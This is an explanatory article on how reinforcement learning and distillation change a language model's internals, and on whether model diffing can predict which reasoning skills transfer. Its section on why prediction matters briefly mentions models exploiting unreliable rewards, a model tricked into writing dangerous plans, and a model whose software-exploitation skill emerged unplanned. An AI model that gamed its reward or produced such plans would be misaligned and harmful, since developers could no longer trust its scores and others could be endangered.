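# What reasoning training changes inside a language model, and whether interpretability can predict which skills transfer

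## Reasoning training, and what it could change

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers make one by further training an existing language model, called the base model, mostly on mathematics and computer code, because a program can check answers in those fields. The reasoning-trained model scores far higher on the kinds of problem it was trained on. Sometimes it also scores higher in fields that the training data did not cover, which researchers call transfer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside such models. One part of it, model diffing, compares two versions of a model to find out what training changed. Researchers do not yet know whether such a comparison could predict which skills will transfer before anyone runs the tests.

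### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The vector the model computes at one layer for one token is called an activation.

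Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately: it expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original length. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, lightly simplified, a layer that receives the residual stream h computes

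h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

with a rescaling step left out. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The model draws one, appends it to the text and starts again. A chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long is this loop run 10,000 times.

The final vector equals the starting vector plus the output of every attention part and every MLP along the way, so a researcher can compare two models term by term to find where they differ. But a change in layer 5 alters the input to every later layer, so a difference at layer 20 may come from a computation that training didn't change but that now receives different input.

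### One problem, two kinds of training

Take the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is (3+1)(2+1)(1+1) = 24.

Distillation is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning written by a stronger model, the teacher. Here the teacher has written out the factorisation, the exponents, perhaps a "Wait, let me check that", and then the answer, 24. The student model receives the question and the teacher's text up to some point, and assigns a probability to the teacher's next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the teacher wrote "Wait" where the student gives that word a 2% chance, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers in its attention and MLP matrices, to make the word more likely, and if its chance rises to 20%, the loss falls to about 1.6. The same thing happens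 at every token of the solution. The update doesn't check whether 24 is right, and the loss gives a filler word the same weight as the token that states the answer.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model starts with only the question. In the version described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek instructs the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and the model then writes 16 attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and the reasoning steps are not graded. In the simplest scoring rule, set out in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. DeepSeek adds an equally weighted format reward for using the markers.

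The update depends on how each attempt scored relative to the other 15. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts reach 24, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of correct attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy limit how much the model changes. If all 16 attempts used the markers properly, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out. If all 16 answers are also wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

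DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by this procedure alone, with no teacher. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 update steps. Its answers grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. RL on checkable answers is now the dominant way to build reasoning models, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

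RL and distillation adjust the same weights, but RL trains on text the model wrote itself, while distillation trains on text from a teacher. RL can only reinforce what the base model already writes occasionally, whereas a teacher can supply steps that the student would almost never produce. This difference can matter a great deal for smaller models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts DeepSeek's own comparison at 32 billion parameters, where the distilled model scored 72.6 on AIME 2024 and the RL-trained one scored 47.0. Many released models have had both kinds of training. DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, then RL, then more fine-tuning, then more RL, so comparing only its first and last versions cannot show which stage caused a given change.

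### Features, circuits and how to test them

An activation is thousands of numbers with no labels. Single neurons, the entries in the MLP's longer list, often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions in activation space that they take to stand for one concept or function. The standard example is refusal. In some chat models, the activation grows along a particular direction when the model is about to decline a request. Barez and colleagues count such a direction as a feature only if changing it also affects the model's behaviour. They also caution that the same model may represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

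A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such directions. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, and its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients. For example, suppose the activation is h = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first entry plus four times the second reproduces h exactly, with a total coefficient size of 7. Five times the third entry also reproduces h exactly, with a total of only 5, so the size penalty favours the sum with one active feature. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients. To find out what (0.6, 0.8) stands for, a researcher or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active. Crosscoders extend the method to two models at once.

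Reading the passages where a feature is active gives researchers a guess about what it does, which they can test in two standard ways. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. If adding a "backtracking" direction to a base model makes it abandon one approach and try another, the direction is enough to induce the behaviour, at least in that setting. Ablation removes a feature or component to see what the model loses. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a transcoder adapter, a sparse add-on to the base model, to imitate what training had changed in a distilled model's MLPs. When they removed the adapter's features for hesitation words such as "wait", responses shrank by more than half, and accuracy did not fall on three of the four benchmarks.

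A circuit is a set of components and the connections among them that jointly produce a behaviour. The best-known small circuit is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern. It uses attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention layer. Suppose a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again. A head in an earlier layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token's residual stream. At the second "Barack", a head in a later layer attends to the token whose record matches "Barack", which is "Obama", and raises the probability of that word. Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected for a two-step computation. Circuits of this kind explain the choice of a single token, and most current methods for finding circuits work at that scale, whereas a chain of reasoning contains thousands of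 such choices.

### Four answers to "what changed?"

Training could build **new mechanisms**, operations the base model lacked, such as a routine for testing an answer by substituting it back into the problem. Such a mechanism should transfer to any field where it is useful and something in the text triggers it. The trained model might even solve problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Researchers disagree about whether RL can do this. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one camp that holds that RL only amplifies existing abilities and another that points to problems the model can solve within a fixed number of attempts only after training. The paper supports the second camp and argues that RL strengthens simple steps the model can already take until long chains of them succeed.

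The two camps may be closer than they sound, because whether a trained skill is "new" is partly a matter of definition. For example, if a problem needs ten independent steps and the untrained model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the whole chain 0.6% of the time. If training raises each step's success rate to 90%, the model completes the chain 35% of the time. In sixteen attempts, the untrained model would have only about a one-in-eleven chance of producing a correct answer, so an investigator would usually record the skill as absent, even though the model could already do each step more often than not.

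Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that base models can already check a result, backtrack or set a subgoal, and that RL mainly teaches them when to do so. They steered base models towards these behaviours at moments chosen with the help of the reasoning-trained model. For four RL-trained models, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap with their base models, but for four distilled models it closed only about 11%. They infer that distillation installs mechanisms the base model lacked, but grant that the low figure may reflect the limits of their method. They also grant that their categories of reasoning lean towards mathematics. If RL mainly changes timing, I would be surprised if its benefits transferred only narrowly, because a model needs to know when to backtrack in legal argument as well as in algebra.

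The gains would be limited, however, because knowing when to use an operation doesn't help in a field where the base model lacks the operations or the facts. They would also stay narrow if the model had learned to check its work when it sees mathematical notation rather than when a step is doubtful.

Training on mathematics also exposes a model to mathematical content, so the main effect could be **more domain knowledge**. Hu and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the distilled model they studied. When a language model sorted 7,000 of the add-on's features by the text that activates them, 8.6% related to distinctive reasoning behaviour and 37% to technical content in mathematics, science and code. If this explanation is right, gains should depend on subject matter and transfer more readily to physics than to contract law. But a count of features does not measure how much each contributes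 to accuracy. Activating text also shows only where a new computation occurs, so a feature that is active on algebra might serve to check the algebra.

The smallest change reasoning training could make is to **style and answer format**. A base model that correctly works out 24 but leaves it outside the required box scores zero under automatic marking, and teaching it to use the box raises the score without improving the mathematics. The hesitation words that Hu and colleagues removed with little loss in performance also seem to be partly a matter of style. If training changed only style and format, the long, self-interrupting style would appear in every field, but accuracy would rise only on tests whose marking had penalised the base model's old way of answering.

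None of these expectations follows strictly from its answer, and several of the answers can be true of the same model. Test scores alone often aren't enough to tell which answers are true. During DeepSeek-R1's first RL stage, its AIME score rose from 59.0 to 74.0. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 66.1 to 70.7, while its score on ArenaHard, which rates replies to open-ended requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Better timing would explain the science gain, because such questions take several steps, but so would knowledge of formulas that physics shares with mathematics. If the RL questions included science, the gain may not count as transfer.

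*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the web pages used to train its base model included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, along with much mathematics and code. A mechanism that was present before reasoning training may therefore have been learned from other models' reasoning.

### Why a prediction would be useful

People use a general-purpose model for more kinds of task than any developer can test. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that users and creators were still discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a model was trained. Barez and colleagues also point out that a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

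Predicting which useful skills will transfer matters because good rewards are scarce. DeepSeek found it hard to build a reliable automatic reward for tasks such as writing, and models trained for long against an unreliable reward find ways to exploit it. Developers could instead train a model on tasks that a program can check and rely on the skills carrying over to tasks that it can't, but they would like to know in advance whether that will work.

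Harmful skills can carry over too. DeepSeek warned that R1 can be tricked into writing dangerous plans, and that its stronger reasoning makes those plans more workable. A clearer example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The UK's AI Security Institute independently confirmed the skill in controlled tests, where the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when given network access and explicit instructions to attack. The tests do not show where the skill came from, so that claim rests on Anthropic's account. Some carry-over was foreseeable because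 coding and security are closely related, but its extent was harder to foresee.

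## Choosing the models and measuring which skills transferred

An investigator needs to measure a gain in some skill before looking inside either model. Reasoning training changes a model in thousands of small ways, most of which probably have little to do with any particular skill. Steering and ablation can identify the changes that matter, but both work by checking whether a behaviour appears or disappears, so the investigator must first know which behaviour to test. The measurement also affects which kind of explanation to look for. If a maths-trained model improved on legal questions only because it learned the answer format, an investigator who missed this could spend months searching for a legal-reasoning circuit, and would probably find a few features that resembled one.

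### Which two models to compare

Released models are the cheapest option because someone else has paid for the training, but they usually differ in several ways at once. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a distilled model and an RL-trained model that both descend from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model solved more problems than the base model no matter how many attempts each was given, and they concluded that distillation can add reasoning patterns that RL does not. But different teams had trained the two models on different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

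In a better-controlled experiment from the same paper, Yue and colleagues ran six RL algorithms in one software framework on the same 2,000 competition problems. They measured how far each trained model's single-attempt accuracy fell short of what the base model could reach in 256 attempts. On held-out problems of the same kind, this shortfall ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points. Since little else varied, the choice among these algorithms probably made little difference. A fair test of distillation against RL also needs one base model and one set of problems, as in the matched SFT and RL models that Shi and colleagues trained.

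Matched training takes a lot of compute, so most such experiments use small models. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026), a single RL run on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 70 hours on eight GPUs. I would still choose a small matched pair over a large unmatched one for a first study. If the two models' training differed in several ways, an investigator can't tell from their internals which difference caused a gain. A clean finding from a small matched pair can be repeated on a bigger model later.

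### Building a transfer table

A transfer table has one column for each training domain and one row for each test domain. Each cell gives the change in score from the base model. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, built one with their library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already tuned to follow instructions, and used RL to train separate copies on algebra, algorithmic tasks, logic and games. They tested each copy on domains other than the one it was trained on, with three runs per test. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from the model before RL in brackets.

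| Test domain | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithmic tasks | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 (+29.1) | – | 45.6 (+21.8) |
| Algorithmic | 13.5 | 20.7 (+7.2) | – | 16.4 (+2.9) | – |
| ARC (grid puzzles) | 6.5 | 4.2 (−2.3) | – | – | 4.3 (−2.2) |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 (+16.6) | 45.2 (+15.6) | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 (+13.3) | 24.7 (+13.1) |
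| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 (+0.8) | – | 7.6 (−0.8) | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 (+22.3) | – | 6.8 (+6.0) |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 (+9.1) | 22.5 (+2.7) |

Thirteen of the sixteen filled cells show a gain, and some gains are large. Stojanovski and colleagues take this as strong evidence that RL develops reasoning skills that transfer well beyond the training domain. I am more cautious, because some quite different kinds of training produced similar gains. Logic and games training raised the cognition score by almost the same amount, and algebra and algorithmic training raised the arithmetic score by similar amounts. The games-trained model also gained 21.8 points on algebra, although games were the category in which training worked least well. Any training that taught the model to answer in the expected form, or to work for longer before answering, could produce gains like these. The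 geometry results fit that explanation less well, because algorithmic training helped far more than games training did.

A column for a control model would help settle the matter. The control could be trained for the same number of steps on a trivial task, so that it learns the answer format and little else. Subtracting the control's gains would leave those that depend on what the model practised.

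Thirteen other cross-domain cells are blank. These matter for prediction because a theory of transfer has to predict where gains will not appear as well as where they will. The domain labels also need checking against the actual tasks. The algebra category includes adding and subtracting complex numbers, so a gain from algebra to arithmetic is transfer between similar tasks. Every domain in the table has answers that a program can check, so the table doesn't show whether such training helps with more general abilities, a question that Huan and colleagues have studied in maths-trained models.

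Stojanovski and colleagues also trained two models on a mixture of algebra, arithmetic and geometry and tested them on established mathematics benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Qwen model's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, a gain of about ten times the standard error of the difference. The score of a similarly sized Llama model rose by only 1.1 points, which could be chance. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but each score has a standard error of more than a point. The same family of training tasks can therefore produce a clear gain in one base model and no measurable gain in another, so predictions will need to account for the base model.

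### From puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a model only on puzzles and tested it on mathematics. They measured the model after each stage of training, which makes the experiment a useful starting point for work on model internals. They point out that an earlier puzzle project, Enigmata, included mathematics problems in both fine-tuning and RL, so its gains in mathematics might not have come from the puzzles.

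They started with OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model that had already learned mathematics but had not been trained with RL. They fine-tuned it on a DeepSeek reasoning model's solutions to four kinds of logic puzzle, using only solutions that a program had confirmed were correct. From that checkpoint, they ran two versions of RL on puzzles. The first rewarded correct and partly correct boards. The second added a bonus for correct attempts whose least likely tokens were especially improbable under the fine-tuned model, to encourage unusual ways of reaching a correct answer.

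To see how the written reasoning changed, they cut each response into short spans and trained a classifier to sort the spans into nine kinds, such as computing, checking, backtracking and hypothesising (making a tentative claim in order to test it). Its labels agreed fairly well with those from the language models that labelled the training data, scoring 0.80 out of a possible 1. The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad problems. In the table, pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts.

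| Stage | Hypotheses per response | Backtracks per response | Longest run of setting up, computing and checking | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 | 1.5% | 16% |
| After fine-tuning on puzzles | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 | 2.7% | 23% |
| After ordinary RL | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 2.8% | 29% |
| After RL with the bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 3.2% | 36% |

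Puzzle fine-tuning changed how the model wrote about mathematics. Checking rose from 0.1 spans per response to 4.0, and the model began hypothesising and backtracking, which it had almost never done before. Ordinary RL then raised checking to 5.6 and nearly doubled computing, but it cut hypothesising by about 70% and backtracking by about 80%. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model could usually find the right approach to a puzzle, detours rarely earned reward, so training removed them. Losing those detours hurts performance on hard mathematics, where the first approach often fails.

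The bonus restored much of the lost behaviour, and pass@32 also rose. But I wouldn't conclude that backtracking caused the improvement, because ordinary RL removed most of the backtracking and pass@32 still rose by six points. On the 16 problems that only the bonus-trained model solved, a combination of hypothesising and backtracking appeared in 3 of its 24 successful responses and 8 of its 488 failures. The rate is much higher among the successes, but that rests on only three responses, and the other 21 successes didn't use the combination.

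A rise in accuracy of six or seven points on 100 problems means six or seven more problems solved, which is close to what luck in sampling could produce. Maniparambil and colleagues also took the bonus-trained model from the training step where its mathematics was best, rather than the step where its puzzle-solving was best, which inflates its score. One of their tables lists no correct responses among the starting model's 3,200, although a pass@1 of 1.5% implies about 48. The overall rise from 16% to 36% is large enough to remain credible despite most of these concerns.

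The evidence of transfer is stronger for fine-tuning than for RL. On AIME25, the 2025 edition of the American mathematics competition, fine-tuning on puzzles raised pass@1 from 9.4% to 27.0%, and ordinary RL added only another 2.6 points. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating a teacher model. The teacher presumably got part of its style from mathematical training, so the student may have copied mathematical habits even though its training problems contained no mathematics.

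### When RL combines skills the model already has

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL can combine the parts of a skill when the base model already has them. The researchers wrote biographies of thousands of invented people, so that no model could have seen the facts in earlier training. They trained some facts into the model's weights and gave others only in the prompt. A typical question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall the partner and the partner's job. The researchers call recalling stored facts and using facts in the prompt "atomic" skills, and a question that needs both is composite.

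The hardest test used relations, such as "advisor", that appeared in none of the training questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned directly on composite questions scored 90% on familiar question patterns and 18% on this test. Another copy, fine-tuned only on the two atomic skills, scored 24%, which rose to 51% after RL on 12,800 composite questions. Copies that had learned only one of the atomic skills improved much less with the same RL.

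Cheng and colleagues then gave the models up to 512 attempts per question. For the copy that began with both atomic skills, the model trained with RL still clearly outperformed the model before RL at 512 attempts, which suggests that it had learned to do something the earlier model almost never did. For the copy fine-tuned on composite questions, the advantage from RL had disappeared by 32 attempts. They conclude that RL can create a new combined skill if the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only makes existing answers more likely.

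The most useful result for prediction is that models with equal starting scores can gain very different amounts from RL. Cheng and colleagues trained other models on composite examples so that, before RL, they matched the atomic-skills model on composite questions. RL then nearly doubled the atomic-skills model's accuracy but barely improved the others. Starting scores alone would not have predicted this difference, but separate tests of the component skills would have. A method that could find those skills inside a model might also predict it.

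Some of the wider claims are less well supported. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of atomic and composite questions scored 43% on the hardest test, not far below RL's 51%, so RL doesn't seem to be essential for combining skills. The advantage of learning the atomic skills first held up across three training runs and in a small Llama model. But the experiment used chains of facts about invented people, and combining two such skills within one kind of question is a much smaller step than transferring a skill from algebra to law.

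### Gains that are not transfer

**Learned answer format.** Suppose a base model solves 40% of a set of problems but puts only 60% of its correct answers where the marking program can find them. Its measured score is 24%. If training on an unrelated task teaches it to format every answer properly, its score rises to 40%, which looks like a 16-point gain from transfer even though its reasoning hasn't improved. Stojanovski and colleagues rewarded correct formatting with 0.2 points, against 1.0 for a correct answer, and saw rewards jump at the start of training as the models learned the format. Their transfer table counts only correct answers, but formatting can still affect those scores because an answer the program can't read counts as wrong.

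One check is to have a lenient program or a human reader mark the base model's answers again. Another is to show the base model a few worked examples in the right format before each question. The examples may also teach it something about the task, so Yue and colleagues left them out. They found that without examples, base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless responses, so some of the advantage of RL-trained models on a single attempt may come from formatting.

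In Reasoning Gym, training on algorithmic tasks raised the geometry score from a base of 0.8%. A score that low could mean that the base model lacked a method for finding the point where a triangle's altitudes meet, or that it had the method but failed to follow the instructions to round to three decimal places and give only the answer. Algebra is a better target for an investigation because the base model already scored 24% there, so it could evidently do some of the problems.

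On tasks with few possible answers, learning to guess can look like transfer. One Reasoning Gym task asks whether a detector will be "on", "off" or "undetermined". A model that rambles without giving one of these answers scores zero, but if training teaches it to pick one at random, it will score about 33%. Researchers can guard against this by calculating the score expected from guessing and adjusting the difficulty until the base model clearly beats it. This is easy with generated problems, because a setting in the program controls their difficulty. A test on which the base model already scores 90% is also unsuitable, because it leaves little room for improvement.

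If a test set is contaminated, meaning its questions were in the base model's original training data, reasoning training may only make the model better at retrieving answers it has already seen. Comparing the model before and after reasoning training doesn't remove this effect, even though both versions had the same exposure, because better retrieval would still raise the score. GSM8K and MATH have been public for years, and a model family that had memorized more of MATH could show a larger gain on it. This could explain why Qwen improved and Llama did not, but so could ordinary differences between the models.

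Invented facts, like those in the biographies Cheng and colleagues used, protect best against memorisation. Freshly generated problems are nearly as good, though a model may still have memorised a method for a familiar type of puzzle. In domains such as law or medicine, where problems are hard to generate, the best option is usually to write questions about events after the model's training data ends.

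Reasoning-trained models write longer answers, which gives them more computation to use on a problem. After puzzle fine-tuning, the OLMo model's responses to hard mathematics grew sevenfold, from 2.8 spans to 19.6. Checking grew by far more than that, so length doesn't explain the whole change in behaviour, but it may explain part of the gain in accuracy.

To test this, an investigator can give both models the same number of tokens. If the trained model writes 8,000 tokens and the base model 1,000, the base model can make eight attempts and submit its most common answer. If the gain disappears under this test, it is still real for users, but researchers need to explain why the trained model keeps going rather than how it reasons. More text doesn't always help. After ordinary RL on puzzles, the OLMo model's longest runs of setting up, computing and checking averaged 14.5 spans in failed attempts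 and 10.0 in successful ones.

### What happens when the base model gets many attempts

A gain can also shrink or reverse when the base model gets more attempts, which has led to a long dispute about what RL does. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Suppose the base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the RL-trained model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. On one attempt, the averages are 6% for the base model and 45% for the trained one. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems and averages over 99%, but the trained model is stuck at 50%.

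Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models solved more problems at small k, but base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. They concluded that RL makes correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that it often loses some.

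A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer by bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On the harder AIME24 problems, they found one for five of the six they could judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter RL-trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Neither result is conclusive, because the hand-checked samples were small and the stricter measure depends on how reliably the checker can judge a long solution. Given enough attempts, the base models also overtook the RL-trained models in programming, where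 lucky answers are much less of a concern because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

Other researchers accept the measure but change the training. In the puzzle experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues, RL raised pass@32, but 32 attempts may be too few, since many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues reported took more attempts than that. The 512-attempt result from Cheng and colleagues is a stronger counterexample, though it comes from a synthetic task. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on mathematics and found that ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. They attribute this to problems on which every attempt fails, which give RL nothing to reinforce.

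Their own method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applies RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models' average. This shows training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but much of the gain may come from the teacher.

I think ordinary RL on mathematics mostly makes solutions the model can already produce more likely, and that it can do more when the model has well-learned components to combine or outside help with problems it can't yet solve. This evidence comes almost entirely from tests close to the training domain. Even the "out-of-domain" test in Yue and colleagues' controlled experiment was another set of mathematics problems, so we can learn little from the dispute so far about distant transfer.

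A gain that vanishes at large k is still worth explaining, but the explanation should be about why success became more likely. In the earlier ten-step example, the base model succeeded on only 0.6% of attempts, but 256 attempts would give it a 79% chance of at least one success. An investigator would then look inside the trained model for whatever made each step more reliable or prompted the right step at the right time. If the base model still fails after hundreds of attempts, searching for a new mechanism makes more sense.

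### A checklist before looking inside

A transfer result is worth explaining if the investigator can confirm the following:

- Both models come from the same checkpoint, and the data and method that separate them are known.
- The training problems contain nothing from the test domain, and the two domains differ in their actual tasks as well as their names. If a teacher wrote the solutions, its own training counts as a possible source of the skill.
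- The base model scores clearly above guessing and well below the maximum.
- The gain remains when a lenient marker scores both models, and it exceeds the gain of a control model that learned only the answer format.
- The gain appears on newly generated or newly written questions.
- The base model can't match the gain by using the same number of tokens.
- Someone has measured pass@k up to at least a few hundred attempts, so it is clear whether the trained model solves new problems or solves the same ones more often.
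- The gain is larger than the variation between repeated training runs, and nobody used the test scores to choose the checkpoint.

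## Measuring how far the model moved, and where

Once a gain has passed these checks, an investigator can compare the two models' internals. The easiest comparisons measure only the size and location of the change: how many weights differ, how far the activations moved on the same text, and how much the next-token probabilities shifted. They require the two models and some prompts, but no dictionary of features, and they can't show what a model learned. They matter for prediction because, in some well-known experiments, the models that changed least did best outside the training domain.

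### A survey of released models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly released reasoning models on twelve benchmarks. Four tested mathematics, and four tested other reasoning in coding, graduate-level science, planning, and medical exam questions. The last four, which they call non-reasoning, tested conversation about a passage, instruction-following, spotting made-up content, and common sense about time.

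They summarised each model with a transferability index (TI). For each benchmark, they divided the change in score by the base model's score, and then averaged these relative gains within each group to get ΔR. The indices are

TI_other = 100 × ΔR_other / ΔR_math

TI_non = 100 × ΔR_non / ΔR_math

If a model's mathematics scores rose by 50% on average and its non-reasoning scores by 10%, TI_non is 20. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics but got worse outside it.

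All nine SFT models in the detailed results had a negative TI_non, ranging from −3 to −166. Five of the six RL models had a positive TI_non, and the sixth scored −7. However, all six RL models started from plain base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already tuned to follow instructions, which had more of that skill to lose.

### One base model, two kinds of training

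To remove this confound, Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained the first by SFT on a larger model's correct solutions, including its long reasoning. They trained the second on solutions that the same larger model generated with its thinking mode off, and the third by RL. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark group | Before training | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, thinking off | RL |
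|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| TI_non | – | −41.2 | −250.2 | +29.3 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the RL model on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

The contrast on non-reasoning tasks is large, but the index exaggerates some differences because it divides by base scores, which can be very low. The base model scored 10.7% on the planning benchmark, and all three trained copies scored between 65% and 70%. The questions are multiple-choice, so 10.7% is probably worse than guessing, and much of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The copy trained with thinking off has a TI_other of +741.5, the highest in the paper, because its planning score rose sharply while its mathematics score rose only slightly.

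The paper reports a TI_other of 68.6 for SFT with long reasoning and 79.6 for RL, but recomputing it from the published scores gives 86 and 84. On the recomputed values, RL has no advantage on other reasoning. RL still did clearly better on coding, where it raised accuracy from 29.7% to 40.6%, while SFT with long reasoning lowered it to 21.9%.

Format could also explain part of the damage from SFT. On the test of spotting made-up content, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A model that had only lost the skill would still get many answers right by guessing, so the grading program probably couldn't parse most of the replies. Nearly 90% of the RL model's positive TI_non comes from one conversation benchmark, where its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without that benchmark, the index would be about 5.

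### How far the activations moved

Huan and colleagues then looked for an internal difference that might explain these results. Their measure, PCA shift, works as follows:

1. Run the original and trained models on the same prompts and record the activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions along which the activations vary most.
3. Calculate each model's average position along those two directions.
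4. Average these positions over all layers, which leaves one point on a plane for each model.
5. Measure the straight-line distance between the two points.

The RL model moved least on all three groups of tasks. Its average shift was 8.5 on mathematics and 3.5 on other reasoning, compared with 19.2 and 6.7 for SFT with long reasoning. Huan and colleagues conclude that RL transfers better because it leaves the model's general-purpose representations mostly intact.

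The survey allows a wider test because the paper gives both a shift and an index for fourteen released models. Across all fourteen, the rank correlation between a larger shift on non-reasoning tasks and a worse TI_non is about 0.7, but it is below 0.2 within the eight SFT models and within the six RL models. PCA shift therefore separates SFT from RL fairly well but does little to predict which model within either group will transfer better. For example, OpenThinker2-7B moved 27 times as far as S1.1-7B, another SFT model with the same starting point, yet had a better TI_non (−35 compared with −166).

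These groups are small, and distances aren't strictly comparable between base models whose activations differ in scale. PCA shift can also hide changes because it averages over prompts. If training moves the activations by +3 on half the prompts and by −3 on the other half, the average position doesn't move.

### Drift in the output, and what the model forgets

Huan and colleagues measured drift in the models' word choices in two ways. First, they took each token the trained model wrote and looked up its rank among the base model's predictions at the same point. The average difference in rank was 0.98 for the RL model and 10.6 for the SFT model trained with thinking off. When they asked for a resignation email, 14 of the RL model's tokens had changed rank, compared with 158 for an SFT model, whose changed tokens included "Wait" and "Hmm". The counts partly reflect length, because a model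 that deliberates about an email writes more tokens.

The second measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(base ‖ trained) = Σ p_base × ln(p_base / p_trained)

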